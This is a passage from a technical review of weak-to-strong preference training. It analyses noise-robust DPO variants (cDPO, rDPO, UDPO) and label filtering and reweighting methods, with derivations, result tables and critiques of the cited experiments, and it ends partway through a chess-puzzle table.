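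Jeon and colleagues did include EDL in their classification experiments, but it did so badly that their implementation may not be a fair version of the method. On ImageNet without distribution shift, the Bayesian student reached 50.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.1 percent for the uniform ensemble and 54.9 percent for the weak models. On Amazon reviews, also without shift, a Bayesian Qwen2.5-7B student reached 63.2 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for the uniform ensemble and 67.7 percent for the weak models. In Cui and colleagues' own classification tests, the Bayesian student matched or beat the naive ensemble.

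The type of weak model may explain some of this difference. In the image experiments with a distribution shift, the Bayesian baseline was 1.9 points behind the uniform ensemble on average when the weak models differed only by seed, but 0.8 points ahead when they had different architectures. Cui and colleagues designed their method for varied supervisors, and the preference experiments did not use any.

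### Weak models that differ only by seed

RAVEN has the same limitation, because its weights can help only if the weak models make different mistakes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds may not reproduce the variety among human annotators, particularly where expertise matters.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how the source of variety in ensembles of five reward models affects how well they choose the best of several summaries. At the largest model size they tried for ensembles, the chosen summaries beat the SFT model's in 90 percent of comparisons when the five models differed in their pretraining seeds, and in 87.3 percent when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A single reward model averaged 85.3 percent. Changing only the fine-tuning seed, as in RAVEN's preference experiments, therefore gave less than half the improvement that changing the pretraining seed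 gave.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues used these ensembles to train policies with reinforcement learning, the summaries doubled in length. No choice of weights would have corrected this, because all five reward models favoured longer summaries.

The shift from helpfulness to harmlessness could cause a similar shared error. Three weak models that have learned to reward full, useful answers may all prefer the response that explains how to rob a bank. RAVEN would treat this pair as easy and use it in the warm-up. Its weights must also stay positive, so it could not reverse the judgement of a weak model that was consistently wrong.

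## Conservative losses for preference labels that may be wrong

Reweighting weak models cannot correct a mistake that all of them make. Conservative losses leave the labels as they are and change how strongly each one affects the student's training. Cui and colleagues used one such loss, conservative DPO (cDPO), in the last stage of their slot-filling experiment. The student's average score rose from 0.721 to 0.724, with slight gains in all three runs. But they did not run ordinary DPO on the same pairs, so the result doesn't show that the conservative loss helped.

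The theory behind these losses is also a poor fit for weak-to-strong training. Most of it assumes that labels are wrong at random, whereas a weak model's mistakes tend to follow patterns that a student can learn.

### Where cDPO stops

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note, *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences & Relationship to IPO*. The method assumes that each label is wrong with a small fixed probability ε. Its loss is the DPO loss for the recorded label, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the DPO loss for the reversed label, weighted by ε.

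Let *h* be the student's margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let *p* = σ(*h*) be the probability that the student assigns to the recorded preference. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

The derivative of −log σ(*h*) is *p* − 1, and the derivative of −log σ(−*h*) is *p*. Combining them gives

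$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}}{\partial h} = (1-\epsilon)(p-1) + \epsilon p = p - (1-\epsilon)$$

This gradient is zero when *p* = 1 − ε, or *h* = log((1 − ε)/ε). At larger margins it is positive, so minimizing the loss reduces the margin. The gradient of ordinary DPO is *p* − 1, which is never zero at a finite margin. If a pair has only one label, DPO can always reduce its loss by moving the student further from the reference model, and β affects only how quickly this happens.

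Cui and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and β to 2.0, so training on a pair stops at *h* = log 9, or 2.20. Dividing by β gives a gap of 1.10 between the two log ratios. Since *e* to the power 1.10 is 3, the student has tripled the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If the rejected response was twice as likely under the reference model, training would stop when the chosen one was 1.5 times as likely under the student. With the β of 10 in an earlier version of the paper, the relative probability would grow by only 25 percent.

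The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the chosen response (the negative gradient) at several margins, with ε = 0.1. It includes robust DPO (rDPO), which uses the same ε differently.

| Margin *h* | Student's probability *p* | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
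| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

cDPO weakens the push by exactly ε at every margin. On a pair where the student strongly disagrees with the label, the push falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. The loss therefore gives little protection against the labels that the student has most reason to doubt. Its main effect is on pairs where the student already agrees with the label, because there it prevents overconfidence.

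The losses are also nearly equivalent at the start of training, when every margin is zero and each pair's gradient has a weight of 0.4 under cDPO and 0.5 under DPO. Cui and colleagues trained their text-generation models with AdamW, which rescales its updates according to the recent size of the gradients and so mostly cancels out a uniform difference like this. A short run could end before the choice of loss made much difference.

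### Correcting for random flips on average

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced rDPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They wanted noisy labels to give the same training signal, on average, as clean ones. Where cDPO adds the loss for the reversed label, rDPO subtracts it and then rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(h) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\epsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}}{\partial h} = p - \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

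Suppose nine of ten similar pairs are labeled correctly, and let *p* now be the student's probability for the truly better response. With ε = 0.1, each correct label contributes a gradient of *p* − 1.125, and the wrong one contributes *p* + 0.125. The average is *p* − 1, the same as DPO would give if all ten labels were correct.

cDPO does not have this property. On the same ten pairs, the average gradient is *p* − 0.9 under ordinary DPO and *p* − 0.82 under cDPO. If the student can't memorize individual labels, DPO already settles at 90 percent confidence because the labels disagree. cDPO lowers this to 82 percent, further from what clean labels would teach. Both still favour the better response, and cDPO simply makes the student less sure of it.

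The correction has a drawback, because rDPO pushes harder on each pair and never stops. The push is still 0.125 when *p* is almost 1, so the loss can fall without limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's performance that random flips weaken by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 1.25 when 10 percent of labels are wrong, 5 at 40 percent, and infinite at 50 percent.

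Label errors also cancel only across pairs that the student treats alike. A large model that sees each pair several times with the same label can memorize the wrong labels, and rDPO encourages this more strongly than DPO does.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports experiments with noisy preferences on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data. In these experiments, DPO performed worse at high noise levels, and rDPO was more robust than DPO and cDPO.

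### Using the weak model's own probability

A weak model usually gives more than a bare choice. If it assigns a probability *q* to the response it prefers, a natural idea is to set ε = 1 − *q* separately for each pair. The cDPO gradient then becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = p - q$$

Training on the pair stops when the student's probability equals the weak model's probability, *q*, so the best margin is again log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The loss is the ordinary one for soft labels, applied to preferences. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same optimum for DPO on noisy data.

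| Weak model's *q* | Best margin with ε = 1 − *q* | Log-ratio gap at β = 2 | Best margin with ε fixed at 0.1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

If the weak model is a reward model, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) is the difference between its two scores. Training then fits the student's implicit rewards to the weak model's rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. A student that fitted them perfectly would rank every training pair as the weak model does, including the pairs it got wrong. The student can only improve on the weak model by failing to fit some of those errors, or by using what it learned to write better text.

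Setting ε individually for each pair works well if the weak model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 70 percent of the pairs where its confidence is 70 percent. The student then learns little from doubtful pairs and more from clear ones. But if the weak model is confidently wrong, individual values of ε are worse than a fixed one. At *q* = 0.99, the student continues to a margin of 4.60, more than twice the margin at which a fixed ε of 0.1 would stop it.

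*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes a similar dependence for students that learn to match a reward model. The method needs a reliable reward model, which has to come from the same possibly noisy preferences. The paper therefore also proposes a pessimistic version, which maximizes the student's worst-case improvement across a family of plausible reward models. A family of weak models could serve the same purpose, but would protect the student only where at least one of them was right.

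Setting ε separately for each pair suits rDPO less well. The gradient becomes *p* − *q*/(2*q* − 1), and *q*/(2*q* − 1) is 1.06 when *q* is 0.95 but 5.5 when *q* is 0.55. The gradient would therefore be largest in magnitude for the pairs where the weak model was closest to guessing, unless each pair also had a weight, such as 2*q* − 1, that decreased as the weak model's confidence fell.

Cui and colleagues used a fixed ε, even though their ranking provided the information to set one for each pair. If the weak models give a chosen answer a combined probability of 0.48, it has 96 percent of the pair's total when the rejected answer has 0.02, but 55 percent when the rejected answer has 0.40. A fixed ε treats both pairs alike. Soft labels had already made a large difference in the supervised stage, so they would have been worth trying here too.

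### The cDPO stage on slot filling

This stage started from the three Llama-2-7B students that Cui and colleagues had trained with the Bayesian ensemble, one per random seed. Each student trained with cDPO for two epochs on pairs of its own answers, ranked by the five weak models.

Cui and colleagues report the scores for each seed:

| Seed | SLU-F1 before | SLU-F1 after | Change | PGR before | PGR after |
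|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.706 | 0.707 | +0.001 | 0.477 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.733 | +0.003 | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.733 | +0.005 | 0.751 | 0.813 |
| Average (standard deviation) | 0.721 (0.013) | 0.724 (0.015) | +0.003 (0.002) | 0.668 (0.166) | 0.705 (0.187) |

Each student was scored both before and after cDPO, so the scores are paired. Most of the variation comes from the supervised stage, which left the student from seed 0 more than 0.02 behind the others, and cDPO could hardly have changed that. An unpaired comparison would be too pessimistic, because it would count this variation as uncertainty about the improvement. The standard error of the difference between the averages would be 0.012, four times the difference itself, making the improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

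The paired reading uses only the three changes, which average 0.003 with a standard error of about 0.0012 (*t* = 2.6). If cDPO had no average effect, three seeds would give a result at least this far from zero about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.008. Rounding also matters at this scale, since the improvement of 0.001 for seed 0 could be almost zero before rounding.

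The evidence favours a small improvement from cDPO but doesn't establish one. Cui and colleagues describe it as a relative gain of 6 percent in PGR. In SLU-F1, cDPO closed about a ninth of the remaining gap between the student and the ceiling. The increase was similar in the earlier version of the paper, from 0.726 to 0.728, although that version used three weak models, a different β and a lower learning rate.

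Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. The most obvious missing control is ordinary DPO on the same pairs, with its own tuned settings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of label smoothing. Cui and colleagues also don't report how large the margins became, and if few pairs reached 2.20, the stopping point had little effect.

The student might also have improved through extra training alone. Two more epochs on the original weak labels would have tested this, as would supervised training on only the chosen answers. A run with the chosen answer in each pair picked at random would have shown whether the weak models' rankings mattered.

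Another important baseline is ranking the samples by the student's own likelihood. In a task with a single right answer, the student's most probable answer is often its best, so it might have ranked its samples well without help. Ranking by the best single weak model would show whether all five were necessary. The ranking weights are a further complication if they come from the supervised stage, since Cui and colleagues chose those using measured performance.

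It is also hard to tell whether 0.1 was a sensible value for ε. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-resistant loss, cites studies that found 20 to 40 percent noise in preference data from both people and language models, and a finding that a 10 percent increase in the noise rate can reduce DPO's win rate by 30 percent. The error rate may be lower here, because the pairs contrast the highest-ranked answer with the lowest. The commands came from a dataset with correct annotations, so Cui and colleagues could have measured the error rate by counting how often the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one.

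### Random and systematic errors

The guarantee for rDPO holds only if label errors are random, with every pair equally likely to be mislabeled whatever the two responses contain. Human carelessness may sometimes produce errors like this, but a weak model's errors usually depend on the content of the responses.

Suppose a weak model always prefers the response without a warning. Its labels are correct on the 90 percent of pairs where the warning is unnecessary and wrong on the 10 percent where it is needed. Setting ε = 0.1 matches the overall error rate, but the pairs that need a warning have no correct labels among them to cancel the errors. On these pairs, DPO and rDPO push the student towards the response without the warning indefinitely. cDPO stops once the student is 90 percent confident in that response, which limits the damage but still teaches the student the wrong preference.

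More data would make this worse, because the mistake about warnings follows a simpler rule than the correct one, and the student would learn that rule better from more examples. If the errors were instead random flips in 10 percent of the labels, the student could learn the correct rule from the other 90 percent, and its estimate would improve as the number of pairs grew.

Cui and colleagues' classification results provide some evidence that weak models share mistakes. On yes-or-no science questions, their five weak models had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, and pairs of models gave the same answer about 75.8 percent of the time. These figures imply that both models in a typical pair were wrong on 16.7 percent of questions, compared with 8.3 percent if their errors were independent. Cui and colleagues, however, interpret the 75.8 percent as low agreement and conclude that the models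 can complement each other because their faults differ.

Some of the overlap is expected, because all the models would fail more often on harder questions. But if they did at least as well as guessing on even the hardest questions, and their errors were otherwise independent, they would all be wrong on at most 14.4 percent of questions. The observed overlap exceeds this by only about two standard errors on a test of 1,000 questions. Still, the excess suggests that the weak models were more likely to be wrong than right on some questions, and no correction for random flips would help with those.

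Systematic errors can do less harm than random errors at the same rate. Tao and Li found this with weak labels, because the weak model's mistakes were mostly on close pairs. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do, but it is the only property of the errors that cDPO and rDPO take into account.

Setting ε to a weak model's actual error rate could be harmful. OPT-125M disagreed with the human labels on 39.4 percent of pairs in that experiment. With ε = 0.394, cDPO would stop at a margin of only 0.43 on every pair, including those where the weak model was clearly right. rDPO would instead start with a push of 2.36 on every pair, nearly five times DPO's.

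### Methods from 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested these losses on much more open-ended text than slot filling. They also proposed a new loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), which applies the noise to the student's prediction. If the student considers the recorded preference correct with probability *p*, and labels flip at random with probability ε, the label should appear with probability (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*). UDPO maximizes this probability. Up to a constant, its loss is

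$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big((1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

With ε = 0.1, UDPO assumes that 10 percent of labels are wrong, even when the student is certain which response is better. Unlike the other losses, it therefore gives little weight to a label that the student's margin strongly contradicts. At a margin of −4, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.12 for UDPO, compared with 0.98 for DPO and 1.11 for rDPO. UDPO's gradient is largest at a margin of −1.10, where the student only moderately favors the response labeled as worse.

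Wang and colleagues also prove that the loss keeps the same optimum when ε, the assumed error rate, is higher than the true one. rDPO, by contrast, needs an accurate estimate. The result also holds when error rates vary between pairs, as long as ε is at least as high as the highest of them and stays below one half. Varying rates are more realistic than a uniform one, but the result still doesn't cover a weak model that reliably gets certain pairs wrong.

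They trained small Llama and Qwen models on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and Reddit summaries, with 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels reversed at random. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model. The first two columns of results give the average win rate over both datasets and all three noise levels. The other two columns show results for larger models trained on UltraFeedback without added noise.

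| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| cDPO | 70.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| rDPO | 84.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 60.6 |

cDPO was below DPO in every column. It did slightly better in three of the four comparisons with 40 percent of the labels reversed, by about one point each time, but worse in all four without added noise. This fits the calculation above, in which cDPO reduces the student's confidence without correcting the bias.

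However, cDPO with ε = 0 is DPO. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, so cDPO should not have done much worse than DPO if the search included small values of ε. Yet with the Qwen model, its win rate on Reddit summaries without added noise was 6.7 points lower than DPO's. Either the search left out small values of ε, or the results vary a good deal between runs. Wang and colleagues report no error margins for the win rates.

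The large gains of the other methods may not come entirely from handling noise. On the unaltered Reddit summaries, the Llama model's win rate was 72.2 percent with DPO, 85.9 percent with rDPO and 86.5 percent with identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO uses a squared loss that trains towards a fixed margin, while rDPO has no stopping point. It is odd that two such different losses both improve on DPO by about 14 points. Errors in the original labels could explain this, but so could a poorly tuned DPO baseline.

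These experiments do not test weak supervision either. The noise comes from errors already in the datasets and from random flips, not from a weak model labelling the pairs. The results without added flips are more relevant because people also make systematic mistakes, though probably different ones from those small language models make.

The theory also assumes that one response in each pair is definitely better, so the best possible student would be certain of every preference. Pushing a student towards certainty on pairs with no clear winner could teach it arbitrary distinctions, so cDPO's finite margin seems more sensible for those pairs.

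In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li study preference optimization over a limited number of training steps, whereas most theoretical analyses assume that training continues until it converges. Their setting is closer to practice and would suit a short stage such as Cui and colleagues' use of cDPO. Im and Li describe how generalization declines as noise increases for DPO, IPO and related losses. Their noise comes from mathematical models of mislabelling and uncertainty.

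Qu and colleagues allow more general errors, where the probability of a flip depends on the pair and on which response is truly better. They show that suitable weights on the two possible labels could cancel the resulting bias. If a pair's better response should be labeled as preferred 90 percent of the time but is labeled that way only 60 percent of the time, the ideal margin is 2.20, while the noisy labels give a margin of 0.41. Weighting labels for the better response six times as heavily as labels for the worse one would close the gap.

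This still requires that the weak model could give a pair either label. A weak model that always picks the higher-scoring response gives a pair the same label every time, so no finite ratio of weights can correct a mistake.

The ideal weights also depend on the clean preferences, which are unknown. Qu and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the weights, and judge it by whether the student's preferences stay the same after they reword the prompt by translating it from English to Chinese and back. In tests on Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues with randomly flipped labels, they report improvements over several DPO baselines, mostly at medium and high noise.

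Checking for consistency makes sense when the label errors are random, because a student that has memorized a random error may change its answer when the prompt is reworded. A systematic error would usually pass the check. For example, a student that has learned from a weak model to prefer responses without warnings will probably prefer them however the prompt is worded.

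## Filtering weak supervision by estimated reliability

Filtering removes examples whose weak labels are estimated to be unreliable, whereas conservative losses keep every pair, including those the weak model got wrong. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked a weak model each question several times and dropped the questions on which its answers varied most. The students usually improved, but most of the gain came from one task on which unfiltered weak labels had made them much worse than their teachers.

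This was supervised training on the weak model's answers, without preference pairs or DPO. Two other studies applied selection to preference training, but neither used a weak model to decide which response was better.

### From repeated answers to an entropy score

Guo and Yang first fine-tuned the weak model on questions with correct answers. They then gave it several versions of each new question. For multiple-choice questions they changed the order of the options, and for mathematics problems they had GPT-4o reword the question. If answer *k* makes up a share *p_k* of the replies, the question's entropy is

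$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

In their illustration, the weak model answers one question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The answer 2% has a share of 0.2 and the other two have 0.4 each, which gives

$$S = -(0.2\log 0.2 + 0.4\log 0.4 + 0.4\log 0.4) = 0.3219 + 0.3665 + 0.3665 \approx 1.05$$

The score is zero when all the answers match and rises as they spread out:

| Five answers | Entropy | Weight on the most common answer |
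|--|--|--|
| All the same | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four the same, one different | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Two, two and one (the example) | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| All different | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. It keeps or drops whole questions, so if four answers agree and the fifth differs, the student may still train on all five.

The last column belongs to a second method, re-weighting, which keeps every question and multiplies the loss on each answer by

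$$w_k = \frac{e^{p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2$$

In the example, the answers 5% and 10% each have a weight of 0.42, and the answer 2% has a weight of 0.16. Re-weighting therefore reduces the influence of doubtful questions but never removes it.

Neither method needs the correct answers, so a researcher could apply both to human annotators by asking them the same question in different words. In all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose, so entropy gives some indication of which labels to trust.

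### Results on four tasks

The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), the commonsense part of ETHICS (judging whether an action is acceptable) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Llama-2-7B supervised Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Mistral-7B also supervised Llama-3-8B.

Asking each question several times also produces more training data. With five versions per question, a filter that keeps half of the questions still leaves 2.5 times as many examples as the original dataset. Guo and Yang therefore trained one student on all the filtered examples and another on a sample of them, equal in size to the original dataset. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the four pairs of models:

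| Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Weak model | 82.4 | 44.8 | 81.6 | 7.3 |
| Student, unfiltered labels | 82.7 | 49.7 | 67.0 | 7.1 |
| Student, filter, sampled | 84.1 | 50.5 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| Student, filter, all examples | 86.2 | 50.9 | 81.3 | 7.8 |
| Student, re-weighting, sampled | 82.4 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
| Student, re-weighting, all examples | 85.6 | 52.3 | 80.6 | 8.4 |
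| Strong ceiling | 88.5 | 58.0 | 86.8 | 11.3 |

Each version of the filter beat unfiltered training in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The sampled filter lost by 1.2 points on HellaSwag with Llama-2-13B, and the filter on all examples lost by 5.1 points on MMLU with Mistral-7B.

Filtering raised ETHICS scores by about 14 points on average, but this only brought the students back to the level of their teachers. On the other three tasks, the sampled filter gained an average of 0.9 points. The version with all the examples gained 1.8 points, and some of that probably came from the extra data and training steps. Guo and Yang give one score for each combination, with no error margins.

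GSM8K is the closest of the four to text generation, but is not a good test of it. The prompt asked for the number first and an explanation afterwards, so the models could not write out their reasoning before answering. Even students trained on correct answers scored below 13 percent. The sampled filter's gains of 0.3 to 1.3 points are small relative to the standard error of about 0.7 on each score.

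Besides the filter, one difference remains in the sampled comparison: the unfiltered student saw one version of each question, while the filtered student saw several. Seeing the same options in different orders could teach a student not to favour a particular position, even if the labels are no more accurate. This may partly explain why sampled re-weighting, which drops no questions, raised accuracy on ETHICS by 7 points. Training a student on a random, unfiltered sample of the same reworded questions would have shown how much the variation contributed.

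### Selecting tokens with a small DPO model

In preference training, the simplest equivalent keeps a fixed percentage of pairs, choosing those on which the weak model is most confident. SePO, introduced in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), selects individual tokens instead. It keeps every pair and its original label but trains the larger policy on only the selected tokens in each response.

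A small model first goes through SFT and then DPO on the preference data. The log ratio in DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share:

$$s(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{weak}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π_weak is the small model after DPO and π_ref is the same model before it. A token whose probability DPO raised from 0.20 to 0.30 scores 0.41, and one it raised from 0.90 to 0.92 scores 0.02. SePO selects the 30 percent of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30 percent with the lowest scores in each rejected one. The larger policy then trains on a loss that compares the average log-probabilities of the selected tokens, much like SimPO's loss but without the target margin.

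The theory supports a response's total score better than a single token's score. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' derivation, a token's reward equals β times its log ratio plus the expected future reward before the token minus the expected future reward after it. The expected-reward terms cancel over a whole response, except for one that depends only on the prompt. They remain for a single token, so the tokens with the highest log ratios may not have the highest rewards.

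The main weak-to-strong test used small Pythia models to select tokens from UltraFeedback for Pythia policies with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo. They are length-controlled, which corrects for judges' preference for longer responses. RRHF combines SFT with a ranking loss.

| Training | 2.8B policy | 6.9B policy |
|--|--|--|
| SFT model | 3.8 | 5.0 |
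| DPO | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| IPO | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| RRHF | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| SimPO | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| SePO, 70M selector | – | 5.7 |
| SePO, 410M selector | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| SePO, 1B selector | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| SePO, 1.4B selector | – | 14.8 |

With the 410M selector, SePO slightly outperformed every baseline, but its 0.2-point lead over DPO on the larger policy is well within the standard error of about 1.2. The 70M selector gave almost no improvement over the SFT model, so poor selection was much worse than training on every token.

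Stronger policies also seemed to need better selectors. When Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a TinyLlama selector on less of the preference data, the Llama-2 policies performed worse than their untuned versions once the share of data dropped below about 50 percent for the 7B policy and 70 percent for the 13B one. That is discouraging for a method meant to let weak models supervise much stronger ones.

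The comparison with DPO is fair in one respect, since DPO trained the large policy directly on the same labels the selector had used. But those labels came from UltraFeedback, not a weak model, so the experiment tests how well a weak model selects from strong supervision. It also lacks a baseline with randomly selected tokens. For Llama-2-7B, SePO's length-controlled win rate was 14.8 percent with half of the tokens and stayed around 14.7 percent as the share rose towards 90 percent. SimPO, which uses all of them, reached 13.6 percent. If SePO works just as well with nearly every token, its lead over SimPO probably comes mostly from other differences in the loss or its settings.

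Yang, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, whose responses are older and weaker than those the model already writes. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 12.0 percent to between 9.5 and 11.7 percent with the four baselines and rose to 13.6 percent with SePO, a rise of only about one standard error. SePO may have avoided the decline because it chose good tokens or because training on fewer tokens changed the model less. Training on randomly chosen tokens would have been a useful control here too.

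### What a filter removes

If a researcher can easily label more prompts, they can replace the half of the examples that filtering drops. A harder problem is that the discarded half differs from the rest. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on mathematics problems. The weak models answered each question ten times, and the filter kept questions on which enough of the answers agreed. The students then trained on the remaining answers with SFT.

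Raising the threshold steadily improved the accuracy of the labels, but past a certain point the students got worse. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. This gave the students less practice on the problems where they might have outperformed their teacher.

Moderate filtering still raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.2 to 80.3 percent when Llama-3-8B-Instruct supervised Llama-3-70B. Shi and colleagues then had the trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers on which it was consistent, and trained a fresh copy of the 70B model on both sets, which reached 81.5 percent. The 1.2-point gain is about one standard error, but this second stage also helped on MATH and with DeepSeek models. When they added the student's answers without filtering them, three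 of four students did worse than before and the fourth did no better. Recovering hard questions therefore seems worthwhile only if the new labels are reliable.

Like Qu and colleagues' rewording check, repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that the weak model makes every time. The answers to such a question have zero entropy, so the filter keeps the wrong answer and re-weighting gives it full weight. A student trained on filtered labels could make fewer random errors, but a larger share of its errors could be systematic.

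*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compared confidence filters with random selection at the same number of examples. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, eight students trained on randomly selected weak labels averaged 71.8 percent accuracy. Selecting the answers to which the weak model assigned the highest probability gave 71.9 percent, or 73.4 percent when the weak model was given five worked examples before its confidence was scored. Filtering by confidence helped more on chess puzzles, where it raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.9 percent.

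Their own method did better, scoring 74.2 percent on the multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 74.3 percent for training on correct labels. It trains a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether an answer is right. However, the network needs correct answers to learn from. For the multiple-choice tasks, these came from another benchmark, MMLU, and the network worked less well when the task format changed. Such a network would be harder to train for open-ended writing, where there is often no single correct answer.

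### Training differently on close pairs

A filter on preference pairs would mostly remove those whose two responses seem about equally good. Tao and Li's weak model made most of its mistakes on these pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that they could still help if the student trained on them with SFT instead of DPO.

They used UltraFeedback, in which language models have rated every response, and defined a pair's margin as the difference between its two ratings. They first divided the data into three groups by margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell as the margins shrank. They suspect, as DPO-Shift suggests, that DPO on similar responses makes the chosen response less likely as well as the rejected one.

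Their method, MixDPO, starts with DPO on the pairs with a margin of at least 0.5, in order from largest to smallest. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the results in percent were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| SFT model | 3.7 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
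| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| SelectiveDPO (drops difficult pairs) | 8.9 | 30.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The benefit did not extend to every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B scored four to five points lower with MixDPO than with ordinary DPO.

SelectiveDPO measures difficulty differently, so it is most fairly compared with a version of MixDPO that stops before the SFT stage. Pang and colleagues report that the SFT stage clearly raised the length-controlled win rate but had little effect on the raw one, which suggests that SFT helped partly by shortening the responses. SFT also gave the student extra training steps, so a control that ran SFT on 7,387 pairs with larger margins would have shown whether the close pairs themselves mattered.

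One of their robustness tests comes close to this. They swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so that DPO trained on the most difficult pairs and SFT on slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7 percent, below that of ordinary DPO. Whether a pair was used for DPO or SFT therefore seemed to matter, although such a large drop from swapping neighbouring groups may also mean that results vary considerably between runs. The method was also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate to 6.5 percent, and raising it to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8 percent.

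SFT on close pairs could plausibly work with weak labels, because SFT only needs the chosen response to be good, while DPO needs it to be better than the rejected one. If two responses are almost equally good, a wrong label does little harm under SFT. But a weak model's margin can be misleading. Pairs that the model labels wrongly with high confidence would still go to DPO, and if both responses in a close pair are bad, SFT would teach the student to write badly.

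### Separating better labels from easier examples

A filter changes the accuracy of the labels, the number of examples and the kind of examples. Training another student on a random subset of the same size controls for the number. A run on the full unfiltered set is also necessary, since a filter is only useful if it makes up for the data it discards. All the students should train for the same number of steps, because a filter that keeps half the data also halves the updates if the number of epochs is fixed. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy on preference data rise and then fall during training, so a filtered student could improve just by stopping sooner.

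A random subset controls for difficulty only if it has the same mix of easy and hard examples as the filtered one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. They also replaced the weak labels on the selected puzzles with the correct moves. The weak model was Qwen3-0.6B, and the table shows the percentage of test puzzles that each Qwen3 student solved.

| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
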